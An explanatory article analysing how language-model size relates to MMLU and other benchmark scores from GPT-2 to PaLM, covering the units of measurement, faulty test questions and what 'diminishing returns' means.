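# Parameter counts and accuracy gains on MMLU and similar benchmarks, from GPT-2 to PaLM

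## Language models, the MMLU test and the question of returns to size

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large ones. From 2019 to 2022, developers made these models far bigger. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 540 billion for Google's PaLM. PaLM's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was only about twice GPT-2's. Whether this comparison shows steeply diminishing returns to size, as it appears to, depends on what the parameter counts and the scores measure.

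### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model with "7 billion parameters" contains 7 billion numbers that encode what it has learned about language and the world, as the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page explains. In a typical mid-sized model, about half of them are in the feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text separately, and a little under two-fifths are in the attention layers, which carry information from one piece to another. The total depends almost entirely on the model's shape. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where N is the parameter count and width is how many values the model uses to represent each piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the rule gives 174 billion parameters, close to the 175 billion that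 OpenAI reports.

The pieces of text are tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged 1.4 tokens. During training, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token in a passage. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

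Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For each token, each of the N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total, and computing the corrections to the parameters takes about 4N more. Over D tokens, then, C ≈ 6 × N × D. The largest model in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had 23 billion tokens. One pass of that model over that dataset takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about two and a half days on a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

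Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3, and at 14% the loss would be about 2. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which no model can do because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain, for example, what name follows "my dog is called". Loss became very important to developers because it falls predictably, along a smooth curve, as model size, data and compute increase. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts this among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning.

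### Why developers bet on size

Until about 2020, most researchers looked for progress in better designs. The idea that scale alone could be enough was unfashionable, according to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the sizes of successive language models: 100 million parameters, then 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. Each increase had brought better text, better results on other tasks, or both.

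Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as scale increased and depended hardly at all on the details of a model's shape. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss. They also found that bigger models learned more from each token. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Other researchers later revised that advice heavily, but developers were still working from it when they planned the models of 2020 to 2022. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole line of work as resting on "the assumption that more parameters will lead to better performance".

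Brown and colleagues also hoped to get models to do new tasks without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, the usual method, means further training on thousands of solved examples of a task, so every new task needed a new dataset. They suspected that a big enough model could pick up a task from a handful of examples placed in its input, with no further training. This is called few-shot use, or zero-shot if the input holds only an instruction. Since a model has to store its skills in its parameters, it seemed plausible that this ability would grow with size too. They tested the idea with GPT-3, which was ten times bigger than any earlier model of its type.

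None of these people thought the returns were constant. Kaplan and colleagues write that their curves imply "diminishing returns with increasing scale". According to Forethought, the leading labs went ahead anyway because there was so much room to spend more. Scaling could still be worthwhile despite diminishing returns, because a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and in the optimistic case the result would be a machine that could do more than half of all human labour.

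### The MMLU test

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but not whether it can answer a question about tort law. Researchers test that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. By 2020, benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy. Models had passed human performance on one popular suite, GLUE, within about a year of its release, and had done essentially the same on its harder successor.

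*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test meant to last longer. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the GRE, the US graduate admissions test. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics and nutrition to abstract algebra, US foreign policy and professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. One question asks which blood vessel surgeons damaged if a man's blood calcium drops after thyroid surgery. Another asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can sue after he ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up to the house and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway.

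Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Untrained workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score where exam statistics existed (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and an educated guess where they didn't. The often-quoted "human expert" line on MMLU charts therefore represents a hypothetical person or committee with near-top marks in all 57 subjects.

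To score a model on MMLU, the tester writes a prompt that starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Up to five solved examples follow, each ending in the correct letter, and then the question to be answered and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

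Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 21% to A, 34% to B, 27% to C and 10% to D, with the rest spread over tokens that aren't answers. Its choice is B. It gets full credit if B is right, the same as if it had given B 99%, and nothing if C is right, though C was a close second. The model also can't write out any reasoning under this procedure, because the tester reads the answer from the very next token. Training could greatly raise the probability of the right answer on thousands of questions without changing the model's score, and a small further increase could then make many of those answers its top choice.

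The other broad test of the period was BIG-bench. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks, each with a baseline from human experts. BIG-bench was a standard measure of general reasoning for years, but Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models had by then passed 90% even on its hardest subset.

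### The argument from diminishing returns

GPT-2, with 1.56 billion parameters, scored 32.4% on MMLU in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 69.3%, according to a comparison by Touvron and colleagues. PaLM had about 350 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and scored about 2.1 times as high.

Another 350-fold increase in size would mean a model with about 190 trillion parameters. Lohn estimated that a one-trillion-parameter model, with enough data to make good use of it, would cost about $650 million. On the same trend, training cost grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the larger model would cost more than $20 trillion, for a gain that could not double the score again. Efficiency improvements would lower the cost, but they would have to lower it by a factor of thousands. Forecasts of AI progress that rely on models getting bigger should therefore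 be much lower.

This argument is serious, and plenty of evidence supports it. Forethought reads the curves of Kaplan and colleagues as showing "extreme diminishing returns", because halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. Lohn converted OpenAI's published results on programming problems into dollars and found that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the success rate from about 64% to 74%. On the same curve, a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91%. Even MMLU's creators doubted that scaling up existing models would be enough to solve the benchmark. They worried about the expense and about a shortage of data, since people write far less about obscure branches of knowledge than about everyday life.

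In April 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, plotted the MMLU results of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. The first two gains were huge and the last was small, which Marcus took as tentative evidence of a plateau. This evidence is thin because it rests mostly on a single interval of thirteen months.

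In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points, so scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI. But Shukla's S-shaped curve is fitted to two models and has a built-in ceiling near 95%, so it has to flatten. The essay is therefore weak support for that conclusion, though it is a good example of how people reason from these scores.

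### Three questions inside the argument

The step from "350-fold and 2.1-fold" to "cut the forecast" depends on three claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

The ratio between growth in parameter count and growth in MMLU score may reflect the test more than the models. Parameter counts can grow without limit, but MMLU scores range only from 25%, for a model that knows nothing, to 100%. From 69.3%, no improvement could multiply the score by more than 1.44. The ratio also depends on how many answer options each question has, because that sets the score for guessing. Marcus concedes that nobody can go from 85 to 115 on MMLU, though he suspected that models had not yet hit the real ceiling. Even so, a better unit might still show falling returns.

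Calling 2.1 the return to size assumes that only size changed. But GPT-2 and PaLM came from different companies, three years apart, with different training data and very different amounts of compute. Their test conditions also differed, since GPT-2 was fine-tuned first and PaLM was given a few-shot prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues had found early on how much such differences can matter, when a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on their test by five points. Lohn says parameter counts are "not a great way" to compare models, and prefers training compute. If better data and longer training produced part of PaLM's gain, then the return to size alone was less than 2.1, and so worse than argued.

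"Diminishing returns" ordinarily means that each extra unit of input yields less than the last. In that sense, returns to scale have been diminishing from the start, even in the years when models improved fastest. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, proposes that the phrase should instead mean results worse than the known scaling curves predict. Diminishing returns in the ordinary sense may do little to limit future progress, as Lohn's programming example shows. When he wrote, the record on those problems was already 94.4%, above the level his curve predicted for a trillion-dollar model, because researchers had found a cleverer way to use GPT-4.

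The distinction matters for forecasts such as the one in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, which plots benchmark scores against loss, marks how much size and data each level of loss should require, and fits S-shaped curves to the GPT-3 models to predict how larger ones would score. The spacing of the marks along the bottom of the chart already reflects that each further improvement takes more size and data. Lowering the forecast because returns diminish therefore counts this effect twice, unless the newer models score below the curves.

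## What the scores from GPT-2 to PaLM show

GPT-3 and two models from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, came between GPT-2 and PaLM. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and its successor Chinchilla had only 70 billion. Google also trained PaLM in two smaller sizes. In the table below, the GPT-2 score comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other scores come from a comparison by Touvron and colleagues. The token counts come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). None of these papers gives a token count for GPT-2 or PaLM. "Five-shot" means that the prompt contains five solved examples.

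| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Test method | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.56 billion | – | fine-tuned | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | five-shot | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | five-shot | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | five-shot | 67.5% |
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | – | five-shot | 25.4% |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | – | five-shot | 53.7% |
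| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | – | five-shot | 69.3% |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how these models rank. Chinchilla scores almost 24 points higher than GPT-3 with two-fifths of the parameters. PaLM 8B is five times the size of GPT-2 but scores seven points lower, probably because GPT-2 was fine-tuned to answer such questions. PaLM 62B and Chinchilla are nearly the same size, but their scores differ by almost 14 points.

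The scored part of MMLU has 14,079 questions, so chance variation gives a model's score a standard error of only about 0.4 points. Differences in how laboratories run the test matter more. Touvron and colleagues list PaLM 62B at 53.7% in one table and 55.1% in another, both taken from earlier work. A gap of a point or two between models from different laboratories is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

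### Points per tenfold

Returns to size are commonly expressed as percentage points gained per tenfold increase in parameters. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about 346 times GPT-2's 1.56 billion. The base-10 logarithm of 346 is 2.54, which is the number of tenfold increases between the two models. PaLM's score of 69.3 is 36.9 points higher than GPT-2's 32.4, a gain of 14.5 points per tenfold increase (36.9 ÷ 2.54).

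That looks like a usable rate. But the same calculation for each step along the way gives wildly different answers:

| Step | Change in size | Tenfold increases | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | × 112 | 2.05 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 to Gopher | × 1.6 | 0.20 | 16.1 | 79 |
| Gopher to Chinchilla | × 0.25 | −0.60 | 7.5 | −12 |
| Chinchilla to PaLM 540B | × 7.7 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
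| GPT-2 to PaLM 540B | × 346 | 2.54 | 36.9 | 14.5 |

DeepMind used the same training compute for Chinchilla as for Gopher, but on a smaller model and over four times as much text. The Gopher-to-Chinchilla row's gain of 12 points per tenfold reduction in size therefore doesn't mean that shrinking a model is enough to raise its score.

The GPT-3-to-Gopher figure is so high because the step in size is so small. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies the effect of any other change by five, and the training text had changed a lot. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling Language Models* that books made up 27% of Gopher's training text, against 16% for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues suspect that the books explain much of Gopher's lead on MMLU, since the two models are about level on some other tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, GPT-3 scored 78.9% and Gopher 79.2%. If Gopher's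 size had simply made it more capable, we would expect a bigger lead there too.

PaLM scores only 1.8 points higher than Chinchilla overall because larger differences between subjects nearly cancel out. PaLM is 13.4 points ahead in the humanities, roughly level in science and the social sciences, and 4.3 points behind in the remaining subjects, which include medicine and business. The average gain of two points per tenfold increase in parameters reflects several differences in training, so there's no good reason to treat it as the effect of size.

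The uneven steps also weaken the argument from diminishing returns. Of the 36.9 points gained between GPT-2 and PaLM, only 11.5 came with the 112-fold increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The other 25.4 came with the threefold increase from GPT-3 to PaLM. If only size had changed, these scores would show steeply rising returns to size.

### Gains within a single family

Comparing models of different sizes from one developer removes most of these other differences. The table below does this for GPT-3, Gopher, PaLM and UnifiedQA. The UnifiedQA models were fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets and then tested on MMLU without further training.

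| Family | Step | Scores | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13B to 175B | 26.0% to 43.9% | 15.9 |
| Gopher | 417M to 1.4B | 25.7% to 27.3% | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 1.4B to 7.1B | 27.3% to 29.5% | 3.1 |
| Gopher | 7.1B to 280B | 29.5% to 60.0% | 19.1 |
| PaLM | 8B to 62B | 25.4% to 53.7% | 31.8 |
| PaLM | 62B to 540B | 53.7% to 69.3% | 16.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 60M to 3B | 29.3% to 43.7% | 8.5 |
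| UnifiedQA | 3B to 11B | 43.7% to 48.9% | 9.2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller ones scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest scored about 37.7% and the others stayed near 25%.

The sizes of those three smaller models are uncertain. OpenAI offered the four models under the names Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and Hendrycks and colleagues listed the first three as having 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. But Brown and colleagues had trained eight sizes of GPT-3, starting at 125 million, and it isn't clear from the names alone which three OpenAI was offering. If Curie was the 6.7-billion version, the jump to 43.9% came with a 26-fold increase in size instead of a 13-fold one, and the gain per tenfold increase falls from 15.9 to 12.6 points. The general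 pattern holds either way, because small models from other laboratories also scored at or near chance on MMLU.

The Gopher family gives the cleanest comparison. Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on the same collection of text for 300 billion tokens each, so the larger models used more compute but not more or better data. On MMLU, a 17-fold increase from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters added less than four points, while a 39-fold increase from 7.1 billion to 280 billion added 30.5. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored only 29.5% despite training on the same books as the largest model, which limits how much those books can explain the largest model's score.

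There is no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the score jumped at some size or climbed steadily. PaLM was trained differently, but it has models in that gap, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Its score rose from chance to 53.7% between those two sizes, so most of PaLM's improvement happened well below 280 billion parameters.

PaLM also provides the best evidence of diminishing returns among these model families. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 28.3 points, while going from 62 to 540 billion, a slightly larger proportional increase, added 15.6. The gain in raw points per tenfold increase in parameters roughly halved, though this comparison rests on only three models.

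The slowdown varied across fields. In the social sciences, the gain dropped from 38.6 points in the first step to 18.3 in the second, and in the humanities from 33.9 to 17.5. PaLM 62B already scored around 60% in both. In science and mathematics, where it scored only 41.9%, the gain dropped much less, from 18.1 to 13.7. If the 100% limit were restricting gains, they would shrink most where scores were already high, as they did in these fields. The remaining subjects fit this explanation less well, because their gain halved, from 28.0 to 13.8, although PaLM 62B scored only 55.8% on them.

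Google also improved PaLM 62B without adding parameters. A version trained for longer scored 62.8%, against 55.1% for the original in the same table. That 7.7-point gain is about half of what Google got by making the model nearly nine times bigger.

UnifiedQA differed from the other three. Its smallest model, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, higher than a GPT-3 model supposedly 200 times its size. Its scores then rose by about nine points with each tenfold increase in parameters, up to 11 billion, without flattening or slowing. The 3-billion model matched the full GPT-3 at 43.7%. So models below 10 billion parameters can gain from growing, despite the flat stretch in the few-shot families. At least part of that flat stretch has to do with the few-shot test, which requires a model to pick up the format of the questions as well as know the answers.

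### Which subjects gained most

PaLM's average score was roughly double GPT-2's, but the changes between the two models raised scores much more in some subjects than in others. PaLM scored about 2.4 times as high as GPT-2 in the social sciences but only 1.8 times as high in science and mathematics.

The Gopher models make it possible to compare sizes with the training data held fixed. Rae and colleagues tested them on 152 tasks. MMLU supplied 57, one for each subject, and BIG-bench supplied 62. Another 20 measured how well the models predicted various kinds of text, and the other 13 covered reading comprehension, fact-checking, general question answering and common sense. For each task, the researchers compared the 280-billion-parameter model with the best of the smaller ones, usually the 7.1-billion-parameter model. The large model did no better on 16 tasks, improved by up to 25% on 57,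 and improved by more than 25% on 79.

These are relative improvements, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. This favours tasks on which the small models did badly. In an MMLU subject where the small models scored at the chance level of 25%, the large model needed only a little over 31% for a big gain. Going by the subject scores in the paper's appendix, 48 of the 57 MMLU subjects had big gains. That leaves 31 big gains among the other 95 tasks, or about a third.

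Part of this difference is an artefact, because the measure used for the text-prediction tasks rarely changes by as much as a quarter, and the smaller models were already fairly good at common sense, so they had less room to improve. Still, MMLU alone overstates how much Gopher gained from size across all the tasks.

Within MMLU, the gains over the 7.1-billion model were largest in subjects that depend on knowing facts:

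| Subject | Gopher 7.1B | Gopher 280B |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| World religions | 30.4% | 84.2% |
| Sociology | 32.8% | 84.1% |
| High school US history | 27.9% | 78.9% |
| Professional law | 28.5% | 44.5% |
| Elementary mathematics | 26.2% | 33.6% |
| High school mathematics | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 28.0% | 25.0% |

The fall in abstract algebra is too small to interpret, since it amounts to three fewer right answers out of about a hundred. But a model 39 times bigger made no large gain in either of the last two subjects. Rae and colleagues concluded from this that scale alone was unlikely to produce breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Their fact-checking results were consistent with this. Larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from ones that the evidence didn't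 settle. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but didn't understand misinformation more deeply.

GPT-3's scores had been just as uneven. It scored 47.4% on college medicine but 29.9% on elementary mathematics, a pattern that would be unusual in a student. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that it learned facts more readily than procedures. When they prompted it about the order of operations, it correctly listed the steps, starting with parentheses, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3 instead of 4.

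The conclusion about mathematics went too far, though. MMLU's scoring procedure doesn't let a model work through a calculation. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that a model answers by generating text, Touvron and colleagues list PaLM's scores as 4.1% at 8 billion parameters, 33.0% at 62 billion and 56.5% at 540 billion. Mathematical ability can improve with size, so something else kept Gopher at chance in high school mathematics.

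Gains from longer training were spread more evenly over the subjects. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher was between 7.4 and 7.8 points in each of MMLU's four broad groups, science and mathematics included. Hoffmann and colleagues found it ahead in 51 of the 57 subjects, level in two and behind in four. Three of those four were college mathematics, formal logic and econometrics, so longer training didn't reliably help with calculation and logic either. (The fourth was moral scenarios.)

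### The same models on other tests

Returns to size also look different depending on the test, even when the models are identical. LAMBADA is a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. RACE-h is a set of reading comprehension questions from high school English exams, with four options each. The Gopher family scored as follows:

| Parameters | LAMBADA | RACE-h | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
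| 417 million | 51.9% | 27.2% | 25.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 62.1% | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| 7.1 billion | 68.5% | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| 280 billion | 74.5% | 71.6% | 60.0% |

On LAMBADA, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters was 19 points in the first step, 9 in the second and 4 in the third. On MMLU, the same four models, with the same training, gained 3, 3 and 19 points per tenfold increase. The LAMBADA scores alone would suggest that returns to size had nearly run out by 280 billion parameters, and the MMLU scores alone that they had barely started.

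The 280-billion-parameter model made its leap on MMLU without being unexpectedly good at predicting text. On many of the text collections that Rae and colleagues used, its loss was noticeably worse than a line through the smaller models implied.

GPT-3 shows a similar contrast. Brown and colleagues averaged its results over 42 benchmarks at every size and found that zero-shot performance rose steadily with size and few-shot performance rose faster. They cautioned that the average isn't a rigorous benchmark in itself. SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language-understanding tasks, is easier to interpret. GPT-3's few-shot average on it was 50.2% at 125 million parameters, 60.0% at 1.3 billion, 66.9% at 13 billion and 73.2% at 175 billion. The gain for each tenfold increase in parameters shrank gradually, from 9.6 points to 6.9 to 5.6, over a range in which MMLU scores stayed flat and then jumped.

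PaLM's results on five tests cover the same two increases in model size. Natural Questions contains factual questions that the model answers from memory, and MATH contains middle and high school mathematics problems that are much harder for these models than those in GSM8k.

| Test | 8B | 62B | 540B | Points per tenfold, 8B to 62B | Points per tenfold, 62B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
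| Natural Questions (64 examples) | 14.6% | 27.6% | 39.6% | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| GSM8k | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| MMLU | 25.4% | 53.7% | 69.3% | 31.8 | 16.6 |
| RACE-h (zero-shot) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 5.8 | 1.7 |

The return to size halved on MMLU, and only RACE-h slowed more sharply. On Natural Questions the return barely fell, and on MATH it rose, though from a very low base. The slowdown on RACE-h came at 49%, far from a perfect score, but it may be weak evidence about PaLM's reading ability. Gopher scored 71.6% on RACE-h with about half as many parameters, but DeepMind gave it five solved examples, while PaLM got none. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that RACE-h scores aren't comparable when the prompt formats differ, so PaLM's slowdown may be due to the format of its prompts.

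## How the unit of measurement changes the ratio of gains to growth

Because MMLU scores stop at 100%, no later model could score more than 3.1 times GPT-2's 32.4%. Parameters grew 346-fold from GPT-2 to PaLM, so accuracy would have grown by a much smaller factor even if PaLM had answered every question correctly. Comparing the two factors therefore can't show whether returns to size are good or bad.

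A commenter on the essay *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* argues more generally that every improvement on a fixed test leaves less room for the next one, so results would flatten no matter how fast AI was progressing.

### The same gain in four units

The table below gives three of the MMLU scores in four different units. An arrow down means that the number fell by that factor.

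| Unit | GPT-2 | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | GPT-2 to PaLM 540B | PaLM 62B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 32.4% | 53.7% | 69.3% | × 2.1 | × 1.3 |
| Points above chance | 7.4 | 28.7 | 44.3 | × 6.0 | × 1.5 |
| Error rate | 67.6% | 46.3% | 30.7% | ↓ 2.2 | ↓ 1.5 |
| Chance-corrected odds | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.44 | × 13 | × 2.3 |
| Parameters | 1.56 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | × 346 | × 8.7 |

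Guessing alone earns about 25% on MMLU, so a model with no ability would score well above 0%. PaLM's raw score is 2.1 times GPT-2's, but this ratio therefore doesn't mean that PaLM did 2.1 times as well.

The size of this distortion depends on the number of options per question. Suppose each model can answer some of the questions and picks options at random on the rest. The scores then imply that GPT-2 could answer 9.9% of the questions and PaLM 59.1%. With two options per question instead of four, the same abilities would have produced scores of 54.9% and 79.5%, a ratio of 1.4. With ten options, the scores would have been 18.9% and 63.2%, a ratio of 3.3.

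Counting points above chance removes this problem and gives a ratio of 6.0 however many options there are. It assumes blind guessing, but a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time. Scores also still have an upper limit of 75 points above chance, so GPT-2's 7.4 could grow at most about tenfold.

The error rate has no such limit, since it can keep halving. It's the natural unit when mistakes cost money. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% adds one point but halves the number of errors someone has to catch. The error rate is much less informative when scores are low. Random guessing gives an error rate of 75%, so GPT-2's improvement to 67.6% looks very small.

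Chance-corrected odds account for both the 25% accuracy expected from guessing and the 100% ceiling. They are the points above chance divided by the error rate. For PaLM, this is 44.3 ÷ 30.7, or 1.44. If a model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest, the odds are the ratio of the first group to the second.

Chance-corrected odds also appear in item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) applies the theory to the answers of 1,000 language models. In its formula that allows for guessing, a model's probability of answering correctly is P = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(η), where η is the model's ability relative to the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Rearranging gives (P − 0.25) ÷ (1 − P) = e^η, so the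 chance-corrected odds rise by a constant factor for each unit of ability. This is exact only for a single question, so odds calculated from an average over MMLU's 57 subjects are a rough summary.

Paquin and Jain also encountered the problem of ignoring the guessing floor when they tested whether stronger models lose more accuracy than weak ones as science and mathematics questions require more steps of reasoning. Ordinary odds, which don't correct for chance, suggested a large effect (a correlation of −0.77). But weak models can't fall much below 25% however hard the questions get, so they appear unaffected by difficulty. Simulated models with no such effect built in produced an even stronger correlation, −0.90. Once the formula allowed for guessing, the actual effect was very small.

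The correction is unreliable for scores close to chance. PaLM 8B scored 25.4%, so its chance-corrected odds were about 0.005, and the eightfold increase in size to PaLM 62B multiplied them by 116. The ratio is this large mostly because the divisor is close to zero. If PaLM 8B had scored 0.4 points lower, which is within chance variation, the ratio would be infinite. If it had scored 0.4 points higher, the ratio would be 58. One of the small GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 24.9%, which gives it negative odds.

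GPT-2's score is far enough above chance that the same variation only moves the ratio of 13 to between about 12 and 14. But GPT-2 probably scored that high because it was fine-tuned. With a few-shot prompt, like PaLM's, it might have scored 25%, which is chance, and the ratio would have been huge and meaningless.

The unit also affects how much PaLM's returns seem to diminish. Measured in raw points, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters roughly halved between the step from 8 to 62 billion parameters and the step from 62 to 540 billion. Measured as the percentage reduction in errors, it fell much less, from about 42% to about 35%.

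None of the four units gives a ratio close to 346, but it's unclear why one should. *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* points out that any two scales that rank models in the same order are formally valid. The essay argues for a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in compute is an equal step, because success rates on individual tasks then follow symmetrical S-curves. That is a reasonable case for the scale's convenience, but returns to compute are constant on it by definition, so it can't show whether they are diminishing either.

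### Faulty questions and the real ceiling

PaLM would have needed to score 98.1% on MMLU for its improvement in chance-corrected odds to match the 346-fold growth in parameters, or 99.8% for its reduction in error rate to match. Even a model that knew everything might not reach those scores, because some MMLU questions are faulty.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, based on a check by 14 experts of 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Some questions have the wrong letter in the answer key. Others have two right options or none, sometimes because a program cut the original five options to four. One econometrics question asks about "equation 16" without including it. In formal logic, the key marks one formula correct and an equivalent one wrong.

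The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. Ten leading models of the time all scored between 55% and 60% on the virology questions, which looks like a plateau, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. On those questions, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to joint first.

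Other subjects left room for improvement. In professional law, the same ten models scored between 61% and 77% after the faulty questions were removed, and most of their scores barely changed.

A model that knew every answer but got all the faulty questions wrong would score 93.5% on MMLU. If it picked the marked answer on a quarter of them by chance, it would score 95.1%. Faulty questions therefore make gains near the top look smaller than they are. When a model goes from 90% to 92%, its error rate falls by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. If faulty questions account for 6.5 points of the errors at both scores, its other errors fall by more than half, from 3.5% to 1.5% of all questions.

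Faulty questions hardly affect the comparison between GPT-2 and PaLM, because PaLM was still far below the ceiling they set. With a ceiling of 93.5% instead of 100%, the error rate falls by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.2, and the odds rise 15-fold instead of 13-fold.

Models can also score above this ceiling, because their answer to a faulty question can still match the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suspected that the models had memorised those questions and answers during training. A score above 95% could therefore reflect memory of the test as well as knowledge of the subject.

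The estimate of 6.49% depends on the judgement of experts, whose agreement on whether a question was faulty was perfect in formal logic but only moderately good in human sexuality and virology. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an independent relabelling of MMLU's high school mathematics questions, 100 of which were also in the sample of Gema and colleagues. The two sets of labels differed on only one of those 100, where one of the 14 experts had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

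### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Prediction loss avoids the problems of answer keys and guessing, and it is usually what people mean to measure when they debate whether scaling has diminishing returns. Much of their disagreement comes from using "diminishing returns" in two ways.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Starting from a loss of 3.00, three such increases would bring it to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The gains shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, while the compute needed for each one grows tenfold. Returns diminish in this sense under every power law in which loss falls as compute grows.

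Gwern uses the phrase differently, to mean a shortfall against the curve. The curve predicts a loss of 1.89 after the next tenfold increase. If the developer trained that model properly and its loss came out at 2.05, the loss would no longer be following the curve.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on scaling, bases his claim of extreme diminishing returns on that small exponent. At −0.05, compute has to double 20 times to halve the loss, hence the essay's million-fold figure. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three every year. But Ord points out that they don't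 change the exponent, so the next improvement still takes the same proportional increase in compute.

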